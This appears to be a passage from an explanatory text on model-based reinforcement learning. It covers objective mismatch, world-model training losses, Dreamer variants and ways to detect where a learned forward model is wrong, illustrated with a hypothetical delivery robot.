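- The *planning term*, $\epsilon_\pi$, measures how far the policy is from the best one inside the model. More computing time reduces it.
- The *model term*, with $\sqrt{\epsilon_M}$, measures prediction error in states that the current policy visits. More data from that policy reduces it.
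- The *transfer term* compares where the best policy would really go with where the model predicts it would go. $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is 0 when these two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Both give more weight to early steps, in line with the discount factor.

With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in the model term is 10,000, while the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the transfer term is 100. The model term has the square because model errors can build up over a horizon of roughly 100 steps and distort the reward at each one. If the model is wrong by ε at each step, the predicted and real state distributions can be tε apart after t steps.

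The smaller factor doesn't make the transfer term less important, because the term's distance $D_{TV}$ already covers the whole run, including any accumulated error. If the model were wrong by ε per step on the best policy's route, that distance could grow to γε/(1 − γ), and the transfer term would then also contain 1/(1 − γ)².

The bound is too loose to serve as a numerical guarantee. If the largest reward is 1, a policy's discounted return is at most 100 at this discount factor, but the model term alone exceeds that unless $\epsilon_M$ is below about 0.000026 nats. The bound is more useful for separating the sources of loss.

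### Why the transfer term is the exploration problem

The proof splits the lost return into three differences, and the robot that always goes north illustrates them. Its best policy is to go south, which is worth 0.860 in reality but 0 in a model that predicts a dead end there. Going north is worth 0.843 in both.

| Difference | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error about the best policy | 0.860 − 0 | 0.860 |
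| Best policy's lead over the current one, inside the model | 0 − 0.843 | −0.843 |
| Model's error about the current policy | 0.843 − 0.843 | 0 |
| Return lost | | 0.017 |

The robot's policy is already the best one inside its model, so the planning term is zero. The model predicts the north corridor perfectly, so the model term is zero too. The whole bound comes from the model's error about a route the robot doesn't take. The bound is much larger than the actual loss of 0.017, but it does show the cause of that loss. The robot has to go south to fix the error, because neither more practice in the model nor more data from the north corridor would help.

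Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore call the transfer term a consequence of the exploration problem, and unavoidable when seeking the best policy overall. Bounds for model-free algorithms contain a similar term. The game can have several equilibria, and the transfer term measures how good each one is. At a good equilibrium, the model is accurate enough about the best policy for the agent to find it by training in the model.

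Designers can reduce the term by starting episodes from a wide range of states, since every policy then produces broader data. When they can't choose the starting states, Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest running an exploratory policy for a few steps to create them.

### Why simultaneous updates can be slow or unstable

The bound applies once the players have reached a resting point, but getting there is a separate difficulty. Every change in the policy alters the data on which the model should be accurate, and every change in the model alters the returns that the policy should maximise. Neither loss by itself shows whether the pair is making progress. Rajeswaran and colleagues compared four ways of updating the two networks:

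| Method | Policy update | Model update | Result on four robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | One small step | One small step | Nearly 100% success in the end, but slow and erratic |
| Best response | Full optimisation | Full optimisation | No consistent progress |
| Policy as leader (PAL) | Small step | Close fit to recent data | Steady progress, the fastest of the four |
| Model as leader (MAL) | Full optimisation | Cautious update on all data so far | Steady progress, slower than PAL |

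The tasks, all in simulation, involved turning an object with a three-fingered claw, orienting a four-legged robot, reaching with an arm, and manipulating a pen with a 24-joint hand. Each method had five training runs per task.

Gradient descent-ascent is slow because the policy takes only one small step before the model changes, although a newly improved model could support many. Best response fails because a fully optimised policy may behave so differently from the last one that the model has no relevant data. The next policy then trains on the model's errors.

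PAL and MAL are based on *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The follower learns quickly and the leader slowly, so only one network changes much at each stage. In PAL, the agent collects data with its current policy, fits the model closely to that data, and then improves the policy a little. In MAL, it optimises the policy in the current model, collects data with that policy, and then makes a small update to the model.

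In principle, the leader's gradient should account for the follower's response. For PAL, this requires a term for how changing the policy would change the data and, through the data, the model. Rajeswaran and colleagues derive this term but leave it out of their algorithms because an approximation without it had worked well in related problems. As a result, even PAL's policy update ignores the policy's effect on the model.

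On standard simulated control tasks, PAL and MAL needed about a tenth as much data as most earlier methods. PAL was also twice as efficient as MBPO, a strong agent that combines model-based and model-free learning.

Which network should lead depends on what is likely to change. When Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the length of the simulated arm's forearm during training, PAL recovered faster because its model quickly forgot the old arm. When they moved the goals to another region, MAL recovered faster because its broader model already covered more of the space. Both results come from a single arm task, but the explanation is plausible for other tasks. For the delivery robot, MAL would be the better choice if the loading dock moved often, and PAL would be better if the walls did.

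Dreamer takes a small step with both networks on every batch, which resembles gradient descent-ascent. Its replay buffer probably accounts for much of the difference in results. Dreamer makes better use of its data by reusing each recorded step many times. The buffer also mixes experience from many past policies, as MAL does, so a change in the actor changes the model's training data only gradually. In a full Atari run of 50 million agent steps, the buffer holds the most recent 5 million.

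### Dreamer 4: a model learned from fixed data

Dreamer 4 removes the channel from the policy to the model, because all its training data come from recordings of people playing Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues train it in three phases:

1. A transformer learns to predict the recordings, including how the players' actions change what happens next.
2. The same transformer also learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, while continuing to predict video.
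3. The policy practises in the model. The transformer stays frozen, and only the small output networks for the policy and the value change.

In the second phase, gradients from imitation do reach the forward model. Hafner and colleagues therefore prevent the video predictions from depending directly on the agent's task. Otherwise the model might predict a diamond simply because the task was to find one.

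They also tried updating the whole transformer in the third phase, which would let the return change the forward model. This brought small gains but took more compute, and they had to keep applying the video, reward and imitation losses so that the transformer would not lose those abilities.

Because the agent collects no new data, nothing can correct the model when the policy exploits an error. Hafner and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the imitation policy. They also compute the video loss only on the half of the training mix that they draw uniformly from all the recordings. The sequences in the other half each show a player completing one of the tasks, and a forward model trained on them would predict success too often.

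In 1,000 one-hour episodes of the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. An imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, made the pickaxe 11% of the time. Practice in the world model also improved Dreamer 4's policy beyond imitation alone, with the largest gains on the hardest items. DreamerV3's diamond rate of 0.4% is not directly comparable because its episodes were shorter and its controls simpler.

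Murphy explains that Dreamer 4 can learn without practicing in the real environment because its model is expressive and its dataset is large and diverse. The exploration by the human players recorded in that dataset should also keep the transfer term small.

In another experiment, Hafner and colleagues gave the model video from all three of the game's dimensions, but recorded actions from only one. In the other two, its prediction quality improved about 76% to 80% as much as it would have with a full set of action labels. In an earlier trial without any video of the Nether, one of those two dimensions, the model predicted it poorly. A model can apply what it has learned about actions to a new place, but it seems to need some record of what the place looks like.

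### World-VLA-Loop: returning the policy's data to the model

Hafner and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of corrective real experience in future work. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds such experience for a robot arm. Its policy is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its world model is a video generator that predicts the next images and whether the robot has succeeded.

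The initial training data contains about 50 successful and 50 nearly successful attempts at each task. The near misses matter because video models often predict a successful grasp even when the gripper is slightly out of place. Without them, the model's videos showed the correct outcome for only 54% of real-robot attempts, down from 90%.

The policy then practises in the world model. Liu and colleagues run the improved policy on the real robot, add its successes and failures to the data, and train a new world model. For the second round, they start the policy again from its original imitation-trained version. With 30 real attempts per task at each stage, the results were:

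| Stage | Place a cup on a plate | Push a cube into a dustpan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| After one round | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| After two rounds | 50.0% | 53.3% |

Because the policy started afresh, the second round's gain can't come from continuing to train the first round's policy. It most likely comes from the better world model, but the evidence is thin. The second round added only four successes in 30 attempts on each task. Its world model also had both more data and newer data, so the experiment can't show how much the new policy's own behaviour contributed.

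The reward signal also mattered more here than in DreamerV2. When Liu and colleagues removed the reward predictor, the share of outcomes that the video showed correctly fell from about 90% to about 70% on two simulated tasks, and from 90% to 80% on the real robot. This may be because success depends on small differences in the gripper's position, which, like the ball in *Video Pinball*, have little effect on the overall image.

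The cube task shows how the loop corrects an error. After the first round, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the world model mispredicted the result of that movement. Real attempts supplied examples of the movement, so the next world model predicted its result better, and the next policy pushed more precisely.

This correction depended on the direction of the error. The first world model was too optimistic about the movement, so the policy learned from practice to favour it, and the real robot's data then exposed the mistake. When a model is too pessimistic, as with the robot's south corridor, the policy learns to avoid the situations where the model is wrong, so the loop collects no data that could correct the error.

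## When a better-predicting model gives a worse policy

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "objective mismatch" for a problem that arises when training improves one measure in the hope of improving a second, although the two are often only weakly related. A forward model is usually trained to maximize the log-likelihood of the recorded transitions, the sum of $\log \hat{M}(s' \mid s,a)$, in the hope that the resulting policy will earn a higher return in the real environment.

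A perfect model would score best on both likelihood and return. Real models have limited capacity and data, so they make errors. An error affects the likelihood more when the transition is common in the data, but it affects the return only if it changes a decision.

### A door that opens ten times in a thousand

Suppose the delivery robot's charging station faces a closed door. Pushing the door opens it, and the route through it takes 12 steps, including the push. The way round takes 17. The buffer holds 1,000 transitions, and 10 of them show the door opening. Model A gives the true outcome a probability of 0.95 on the other 990 transitions but only 0.1 on these 10. Model B gives it 0.9 on all of them. The log-likelihoods are

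$$A:\; 990 \ln 0.95 + 10 \ln 0.1 = -73.8 \qquad\qquad B:\; 1000 \ln 0.9 = -105.4$$

Values closer to zero are better, so A predicts the data better overall. To see what each model does to the policy, suppose that all the remaining probability goes to nothing happening: the door stays shut, or the robot stays where it is. A step that succeeds with probability p then takes 1/p attempts on average, and the two routes have these average lengths:

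| Route | Real building | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the door | 12 steps | 21.6 steps | 13.3 steps |
| The way round | 17 steps | 17.9 steps | 18.9 steps |

A policy trained in model A goes around the door because the model predicts that it will take ten pushes to open, while a policy trained in model B goes through it. With a discount factor of 0.99, B's policy gets a discounted return of 0.886 in the real building, compared with 0.843 for A's.

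As with the south corridor, the robot then collects no data that could correct the error, and door transitions make up a smaller share of the buffer as other records come in. If the loss gave each door transition a weight of 2.5, B would have the better score.

### Likelihood and reward in two simulated tasks

Lambert and colleagues tested how closely the two measures agree. Their agent, PETS, uses the model to search for a good sequence of actions at every step. It has no actor, so any loss of reward comes from planning with the model. They tested it on cartpole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, and half cheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot has to run.

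Researchers trained 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half cheetah, and measured the average reward over ten trials with each. They compared it with the model's log-likelihood on three kinds of data: expert runs, runs the agent had collected while learning, and points from across the whole state space. Models with higher likelihood tended to earn higher reward, but with a lot of scatter, and the trend weakened as the data extended beyond expert runs. Neither task showed a clear relationship on data from the whole state space, so a model's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well it would control the robot.

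Some of the scatter came from how they measured likelihood. The correlation rose slightly when they computed likelihood on unbroken stretches of a run instead of shuffled single steps.

Cartpole models trained on the whole state space also reached their highest reward and their lowest validation error at very different points in training. Validation error was still falling slowly after 500 passes through the data. Keeping the model with the lowest validation error, as is common practice, would therefore have missed the best model for control.

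In another experiment, Lambert and colleagues took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, which held about 1% of the weights, that would lower the reward. They heavily penalized any drop in likelihood. The altered model earned only 98, even though its likelihood was slightly higher. The actions planned with the two models were similar except around the 25th step, where a small change in the predictions led to a different decision. The experiment shows that a model with a high likelihood can still earn a low reward, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

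### Giving more weight to relevant data

As a first remedy, Lambert and colleagues reduced the weight of transitions far from an expert run. A transition y at distance $d^*(y)$ from the run got the weight

$$\omega(y) = c\,e^{-d^*(y)}$$

where c is a constant. In cartpole, this improved the reward when the training set was small but made results more variable when it was large. Performance also fell when all the training points lay very close to the expert run, because the model then had no data on what happens when the cart strays from it.

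The method needs an expert run, which an agent that is still learning doesn't have. Weighting transitions by their reward would remove that need, but Lambert and colleagues warn that it would concentrate accuracy near the goal and neglect the steps that lead there. For the delivery robot, all the weight would go to the last step before the dock and none to the door.

They also found that extra data can slow learning. Adding up to 20,000 transitions from random cartpole runs that had little to do with the task slowed it somewhat, because the network used capacity to fit them and adapted less quickly to relevant data. Having the delivery robot tour the basement could slow its learning in the same way.

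### Four families of remedy

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 46 papers on the problem and sorted them into four families:

- *Distribution correction* gives more weight to some of the model's training data, for example to transitions that resemble the current policy's behaviour.
- *Control as inference* treats model learning and policy learning as a single problem of probabilistic estimation, with objectives derived from it for both.
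- *Value equivalence* trains the model to predict states that have the right value, even if other details are wrong.
- *Differentiable planning* calculates how a change in the model would change the policy trained in it, and adjusts the model to improve that policy's results.

Differentiable planning is the most direct remedy, but it takes a lot of computation because every update to the model must account for the policy that would result. Wei and colleagues describe one such method that beat likelihood training on cartpole and one locomotion task when the network was small or the state contained distracting variables. Several value-equivalent methods also gained most when the researchers restricted the model, and one of them found much the same solution as likelihood training when the network was large enough. The case for these remedies is therefore strongest when the model can't represent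 everything in the environment.

### One objective for the model and the policy

As the previous section explained, Dreamer does not train its forward model to raise the return, because the model could then simply predict that the robot's first step ends at the dock. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) includes the return in the model's objective without allowing this. It trains the model and the policy to maximise the same quantity, which is never higher than the logarithm of the real expected return, so increasing it raises a guaranteed minimum for the agent's real performance.

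Let p be the real environment's dynamics and q the model's, and assume every reward is positive. The derivation has four main steps:

1. *Replace discounting with a random stopping time.* If a run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, it reaches step t with probability γᵗ. The expected discounted return equals the expected reward at the final step, divided by 1 − γ.
2. *Average over the model's runs instead of real ones.* The average stays the same if each run gets a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the model. The policy's action probabilities cancel, which leaves a product of ratios $p_t/q_t$. Here $p_t$ is the real probability of the state that follows step t, and $q_t$ is its probability in the model.
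3. *Take the logarithm.* The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives a lower bound, and the product of ratios becomes a sum.
4. *Remove the random stopping time.* Each term for step t now gets the weight γᵗ.

The result is

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q,\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \tilde{r}_t\Big]$$

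$$\tilde{r}_t = (1-\gamma)\log r_t + \log\frac{p_t}{q_t} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)$$

The ratio term penalises outcomes that are more likely in the model than in reality. If the model gives an outcome a probability of 0.5 and the true probability is 0.05, the adjusted reward falls by 2.3. Doubling the task reward at one step adds only 0.007 when γ is 0.99. Jumping straight to the dock has a real probability of zero, so the penalty for predicting it is infinite.

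The objective still favours an optimistic model when the environment is random. Eysenbach and colleagues show that, for a tighter version of the bound, the best model gives each run a probability proportional to its real probability times its return. High-return runs therefore happen more often in the model than in reality. The ratio term corrects the policy's calculated return for this difference.

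### Telling real transitions from predicted ones

The agent can't calculate the ratio directly because it doesn't know p. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate it with a classifier, C. They pair each recorded transition with the model's prediction from the same state and action, and train the classifier to output the probability that a transition is real. Since it trains on equal numbers of both, the best possible output is p/(p + q), and so

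$$\log\frac{C}{1-C} = \log\frac{p}{q}$$

A classifier output of 0.2, for example, gives −1.39. The policy trains on the model's rollouts with the adjusted reward. The model trains to predict next states that the critic scores highly and the classifier rates as real. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce data that another can't distinguish from real examples. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is the best possible one.

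In small grid worlds, the full method worked as the theory predicts. In one grid world, random noise often moved the agent off course. In the learned model, this noise pushed the agent towards the goal, and the agent learned faster than one trained with the correct dynamics. In another, the model had to make the same predictions for all the cells in each 3-by-3 block, so it blurred the walls. The classifier's penalty kept the policy away from areas where the model was wrong, and the agent reached the goal. Without the penalty, the agent tried to walk through a wall and never reached the goal.

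### Where the practical algorithm departs from the theory

In larger tasks with continuous actions, the penalty made results worse. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that the penalty discourages the policy from going where the model is wrong, which is the opposite of what an exploration bonus based on model error does.

For these tasks they therefore used a variant called MnM-approx. The model keeps the new objective, but the policy maximises the ordinary task reward, so the two no longer share an objective and the lower bound no longer applies. They also left the critic's value out of the model's loss for the first 200,000 training batches, because early value estimates were poor.

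MnM-approx performed about as well as MBPO, which trains its model for likelihood, on three standard locomotion tasks. On four tasks with a robotic claw, where contact between the claw and objects makes the dynamics hard to learn, it beat MBPO on all four and a model-free agent on two. On a drawer-opening task, its value estimates were more accurate and stable than MBPO's. MBPO's estimates were very high, which suggested that its policy was exploiting errors in the model.

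These results support the new way of training the model, but they don't show that including the return helped, because the new loss added both the classifier and the critic's value. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the claw results came from more accurate predictions by the adversarially trained model. The model's optimism was visible in other tasks. In one, it predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it. The researchers suggest this optimism could make exploration easier, since the policy finds reward sooner in imagination, but they did not test that separately.

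### Models that predict value

A value-aware model doesn't have to predict the next state correctly if it predicts one with the right value. The simplest loss of this kind compares the critic's value for the real next state with its average value over the model's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}' \sim \hat{M}}\big[V(\hat{s}')\big] - V(s')\Big)^2$$

MuZero uses a related loss that compares the predicted value with a target built from real rewards and a later value estimate. It also trains the model to predict rewards. Wei and colleagues report that TD-MPC, a family of agents that predict values, rewards and latent states, outperformed DreamerV3 across 104 continuous control tasks.

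In the door example, this reverses the ranking of the two models, so the loss now favours B. Suppose the critic values the state at 0.895 when the door is open and 0.843 when it is shut, because the current policy then goes round. On a push, model A's prediction is off by 0.9 × 0.052 = 0.047 and model B's by 0.005. On an ordinary step, standing still instead of advancing changes the value by less than 0.01, so both models' errors are tiny. Over all 1,000 transitions, the squared errors add up to at least 0.022 for A and at most 0.0013 for B.

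This works only because the critic already gives the open door a higher value. If the robot had never gone through the door and the critic valued both situations equally, the loss would not penalize model A's mistake. A value-aware loss can therefore give no weight to the errors that matter most for exploration.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved that when the model is probabilistic and training uses one sampled prediction at a time, sampling adds the variance of the predicted values to the loss. Training then favours models that underestimate randomness.

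Suppose, for example, that a door opens on 70% of pushes, and the value is 1 if it opens and 0 if it doesn't. A correct model's sampled prediction differs from the real outcome 42% of the time, so its average loss is 0.42. A model that always predicts an open door is wrong 30% of the time, so its loss is lower, at 0.30. Voelcker and colleagues fix this by drawing at least two predictions, estimating their variance and subtracting it from the loss. In this example, the correct model's loss falls to 0.21, while the other model's stays at 0.30.

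Their correction fixes the model's training, but MuZero's loss also trains the critic, and a critic that matches values on average can still be wrong about individual states. They recommend training the critic with a separate, standard loss. MuZero avoids the problem by using a deterministic model. They prove that, under certain continuity conditions, such a model can still predict one-step average values exactly in a random environment.

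Voelcker and colleagues tested the correction on seven difficult simulated tasks, three with a humanoid and four with a dog. It clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks and made less difference on the dog tasks. The simpler loss generally worked better than the MuZero-style one. This partly conflicts with Eysenbach and colleagues, who found that a value-aware loss did poorly on a robotic claw task. Voelcker and colleagues used a latent-state model and an additional loss for predicting the next latent state. Without that additional loss, their agent made almost no progress on the humanoid tasks, so the value-aware loss was useful there mainly as an addition to prediction.

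### Rebalancing the losses in Dreamer

A designer can also keep Dreamer's losses and change their weights. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that DreamerV2 sums its image loss over 12,288 values (64 × 64 pixels in three colours), while the reward is a single number. In the paper's tests on robotic tasks, the reward loss was about a hundredth of the image loss.

Multiplying the reward loss by 10 or 100 made the agent learn much faster on three tasks. In one of them, a robot arm has to pull up a lever. With the default weight, the model had learned that the lever moves whenever the arm does, so it predicted success in a run where the arm had failed to lift it. With a weight of 100, the model represented the lever correctly. Training on rewards alone, without images, gave poor and inconsistent results.

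The best weight varies between tasks, so HarmonyDream learns one for each loss. It minimises

$$\sum_i \left[\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\mathcal{L}_i + \log(1+\sigma_i)\right]$$

where the sum covers the image, reward and dynamics losses, and each $\sigma_i$ is a learned positive number. Making $\sigma_i$ larger shrinks the first term but raises the second. The best weight for a loss with average size L is

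$$\frac{1}{\sigma} = \frac{2}{L + \sqrt{L^2 + 4L}}$$

An image loss of 100 gets a weight of 0.0099, and a reward loss of 1 gets 0.62. After weighting, they contribute 0.99 and 0.62, so the image loss no longer dominates. The 1 inside the logarithm prevents extreme weights. For example, it reduces the weight on a loss of 0.01 from 100 to 9.5.

HarmonyDream reached success rates above 75% on one hard manipulation task and above 90% on another, where DreamerV2 learned nothing useful on either. Applied to DreamerV3, it raised the mean score on the Atari 100k benchmark to 136.5% of human performance. The gains were small on standard control tasks and on Crafter, a simple survival game, where the important objects are large and the images contain little else.

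These results may also explain why blocking the reward's gradients barely changed DreamerV2's average Atari score. At the default weight, the reward contributed little to the latent state.

Rebalancing is a mild form of coupling because the model still has to predict whole images. It helps when the network would otherwise neglect something small but important, like the lever. It wouldn't necessarily correct model A, which can predict the reward at the dock perfectly and still be wrong about the door.

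### The case against fitting the model to one task

A model trained only to predict value may be less useful when the task changes. Suppose a position in the north corridor and one in the south corridor are each five steps from the robot's dock. Both have a value of 0.95, so a value-aware loss doesn't penalise the model for confusing them. If the dock is moved into the north corridor, the two positions have different values, but the old predictions don't distinguish them. A model trained to predict the robot's position would still work.

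Wei and colleagues point out that many different models can predict the same values for one task. Requiring the right values for more policies and value functions rules out more of these models, until only the true dynamics remain. Training on many tasks should therefore reduce the problem. TD-MPC's results fit this. After training on 80 tasks, it performed almost twice as well on new ones as an agent that started from scratch. However, its developers did not check whether the model had become more accurate, and the training loss also included latent-state prediction.

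There is little direct evidence that reusing an optimistic model on other tasks does harm. Eysenbach and colleagues reused an optimistic grid-world model for three new goals. It made little difference on two of them. The third was difficult but similar to the original task, and the agent succeeded only with the optimistic model. The one goal that differed much from the original was also easy to reach, so this was a weak test of transfer. Wei and colleagues consider it an open question whether optimism learned for one task helps or hurts on another.

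Training for likelihood doesn't guarantee transfer to new tasks either. When Lambert and colleagues reused their cartpole models to move the cart to new positions, performance was worse the further the goal was from the centre, where most of the training data came from.

The concern about transfer applies even to an agent with a single task if it also has an exploration bonus. The bonus defines a second value function, which changes as the agent explores. A model fitted only to the task's value could represent a known corridor and an unexplored one the same way, and a policy trained on the bonus inside that model could not reliably find the unexplored one.

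## Finding where the forward model is wrong

Changing the loss, as HarmonyDream does, only helps the forward model learn from data the agent has already recorded. As the policy improves, the agent follows one route more often, and the replay buffer fills with data from that route. Dreamer draws most of its training data uniformly from the buffer, so its batches have the same imbalance. The forward model becomes very accurate along that route but can stay inaccurate elsewhere.

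### How training neglects rare transitions

Suppose the delivery robot's buffer holds 1,000,000 transitions, or about 59,000 trips through the north corridor. The randomness in Dreamer's actor makes the robot turn south about once in 200 visits to the fork, and it turns back at the next step. That gives nearly 300 brief visits. To keep the numbers round, say there are 250, with two transitions each. A batch of 1,024 steps then contains on average

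$$1{,}024 \times \frac{500}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.5$$

transitions from the south corridor. Dreamer draws sequences of 64 consecutive steps, so the two transitions from one visit usually arrive together, and about 77% of batches contain none at all.

The model still trains on these 500 transitions. At a replay ratio of 32, it trains on each one about 32 times before a full buffer discards it, which may be enough for a network with spare capacity to learn the mouth of the corridor. But even if the model's error on these transitions were 100 times its error elsewhere, they would contribute less than 5% of the total loss. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) makes a similar criticism of uniform sampling, especially for tasks where rewards are rare.

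Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, argues that the longer an agent trains, the more likely its world model is to overfit to the states its policy visits. He compares the agent to a commuter in a new city who settles on one route to work and forms a mental map of only that route. The map doesn't help the commuter when a road closes or a shortcut opens.

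One of Balloch's tests used a maze with lava. Dreamer adapted fully when harmless lava became deadly, but when deadly lava became safe and opened a shortcut, it never found the shortcut. An agent with a model made of symbolic rules did. Agents in Sutton's earlier mazes also noticed a blocked path but missed a new one. The result fits Balloch's argument but doesn't prove it, because he measured return, not the model's error in different places. An agent that avoids lava also collects no data showing that lava is safe, so its model would be wrong even without overfitting.

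Successes can crowd out failures in the same way. Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, trained a Dreamer-style agent to carry a message across a grid while avoiding an enemy. Wins were rare at first, so the model was slow to learn from them. Later the policy won most episodes, which left few failed episodes for training the model. Nguyen and Lee say this could harm the model's generalisation, but they did not measure whether it did.

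Their remedy multiplies the prediction loss for each type of episode by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{episodes in the buffer}}{\text{episodes of this type}}}$$

With 9,500 wins and 500 losses, each won game gets a weight of 1.03 and each lost game 4.47. If prediction errors are equal, lost games' share of the training loss rises from 5% to about 19%. Nguyen and Lee also sampled recent and badly predicted experience more often, so their results don't show how much the weights contributed.

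### Four faults and how to tell them apart

"Overfitting" can refer to several different problems with a forward model, and each needs its own remedy:

| Fault | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No data | High error in places missing from the buffer | Record trajectories with other policies and plot the model's error against visit counts |
| Data sampled too rarely | High error in places the buffer does cover | Train a copy of the model with more draws from those places and see whether the error falls |
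| Memorised early data | Low error on stored sequences, higher error on new ones from the same places | Compare the model with one trained from scratch on the current buffer, using held-out sequences |
| A policy that seeks out the model's errors | High return in the model, low return in reality | Run the policy in both from the same starting states |

The south corridor has two of these faults. The robot has 500 transitions from the entrance, and sampling them more often could correct the model there. It has none from the far end, so changing the sampling won't help, and the robot has to go there to collect some.

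The held-out trajectories should come from other policies, such as an older version of the agent, a scripted controller or an exploring policy, because data from the current policy would have the same imbalance as the buffer.

Early data can dominate training because it has been in the buffer longest. While the buffer is still filling, the nth transition has been drawn about R ln(N/n) times by the time the buffer holds N transitions, where R is the replay ratio. With R = 32 and N = 1,000,000, the model has trained about 147 times on transition number 10,000 and 22 times on number 500,000. Researchers call an agent's excessive reliance on its first experiences *primacy bias*. If the environment changes, the model also keeps training on old records that are no longer true.

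The policy trains on many predictions in a row, so a model with a small one-step error can still produce poor rollouts. To measure multi-step error, the designer starts the model from a recorded state, feeds it the recorded actions, and compares its predictions with the recording after, say, 1, 5 and 15 steps. If a model has a 99% chance of being right at each step, it gets through 15 steps without a mistake 86% of the time. At 95%, that falls to 46%.

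Comparing predicted with realised return can only reveal errors that affect what the policy does. The two would match for the robot that always goes north, even though its model is wrong about the south corridor. A mismatch can also come from the critic, which estimates everything beyond the end of the rollout, so it helps to check the predicted rewards within the rollout separately from the critic's estimate.

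### Agents that cannot correct their own model

A low average error on stored data guarantees little once a new policy departs from the one that collected the data. *Deep SPI* (2025) calls this the *out-of-trajectory* problem. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, studied it by training three kinds of DreamerV3 agent on 31 tasks:

- The *Active* agent collected its own data as usual.
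- The *Passive* agent collected nothing and trained on the Active agent's final buffer.
- The *Tandem* agent trained on the same batches as the Active agent, in the same order, but started from different random weights.

In a small maze, only the Active agent reached the goal. Chen and colleagues counted how often the buffer contained each place along an agent's final path. The median count was 650 for the Active agent, 54.5 for the Passive agent and 37 for the Tandem agent. The model's error was low along the Active agent's whole path, whereas the other two agents entered places where the model had little data.

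Chen and colleagues attribute this to the other agents' lack of data to correct their models. When the Active agent's policy exploited an error in its model, the agent went to the place where the model was wrong and recorded what happened. The other agents' policies kept training on such errors. Once one of these policies reached an unfamiliar state, the model's poor predictions led to poor actions, which led to more unfamiliar states.

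In one experiment, the Tandem agent received an exact copy of the Active agent's world model at every training step, to separate the model's effect from the policy's. Its score nearly matched the Active agent's on a hopping task. A large gap remained on a task with a four-legged robot, so a model that was good enough for one policy was not always good enough for another.

A Passive agent trained only on the second half of the buffer, collected after the Active agent had become competent, scored lower, and its model had a much higher error on the states it visited. The clumsy early episodes had covered situations that the later ones avoided.

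Counting visits works in a maze but not with camera images, where almost no two states are identical. Chen and colleagues therefore used a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{model loss on the policy's new trajectories}}{\text{model loss on trajectories from the buffer}}$$

They checked it every 5,000 steps over four real episodes. When it exceeded 1.35, the Passive agent collected 2,000 steps of its own. The added data averaged 5.67% of the buffer across the 31 tasks, and the agent did about as well as one that added 10% on a fixed schedule.

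The ratio can give false alarms. A robot that starts to pass the television in the lobby, for example, would raise the ratio without having found anything new to learn. The model may also mispredict details that don't affect the task, so its loss can be high when the policy is doing well. Chen and colleagues therefore call model loss a pessimistic indicator.

### Weak world models behind strong Pong players

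An agent's score is a poor guide to the quality of its world model. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents that learn a policy and a world model together, then froze each final world model and trained a new policy inside it from scratch, using the agent's own learning method. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21.

In a second experiment, each original agent trained for 50% longer than usual, with the model either still learning or frozen during the extra period.

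| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model | Original policy after extra training, model learning | Original policy after extra training, model frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 1.0 | −21.0 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 21.0 | 8.8 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 14.8 | 18.9 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 |

All five new policies did far worse than the originals. Lu and colleagues repeated the first test on the 26 games of Atari 100k with every agent except DIAMOND, which would have taken too much computing time. For each agent, the new policies scored lower than the originals in at least 22 games, and for STORM they scored lower in all 26. Lu and colleagues trained each agent only once, so individual scores are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent gap.

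Videos generated by the models showed some of the errors. The videos looked consistent when an agent's own policy chose the actions, but when a controller trained separately in the real game chose them, the ball vanished, reversed direction for no reason or bounced wrongly off a paddle, and in one model the paddle failed to respond. Testing a model with other policies is useful because it can reveal errors that don't appear under the agent's own policy.

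Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may only need to generate useful practice close to what the policy already does, while new data keeps correcting it. If so, freezing the model should hurt the original policy. It did for DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER, but not for Simulus. STORM's score barely changed in the comparison above but fell to −7.2 when the researchers froze its model halfway through normal training. Continual correction therefore seems to explain part of the gap, and more of it for some agents than others.

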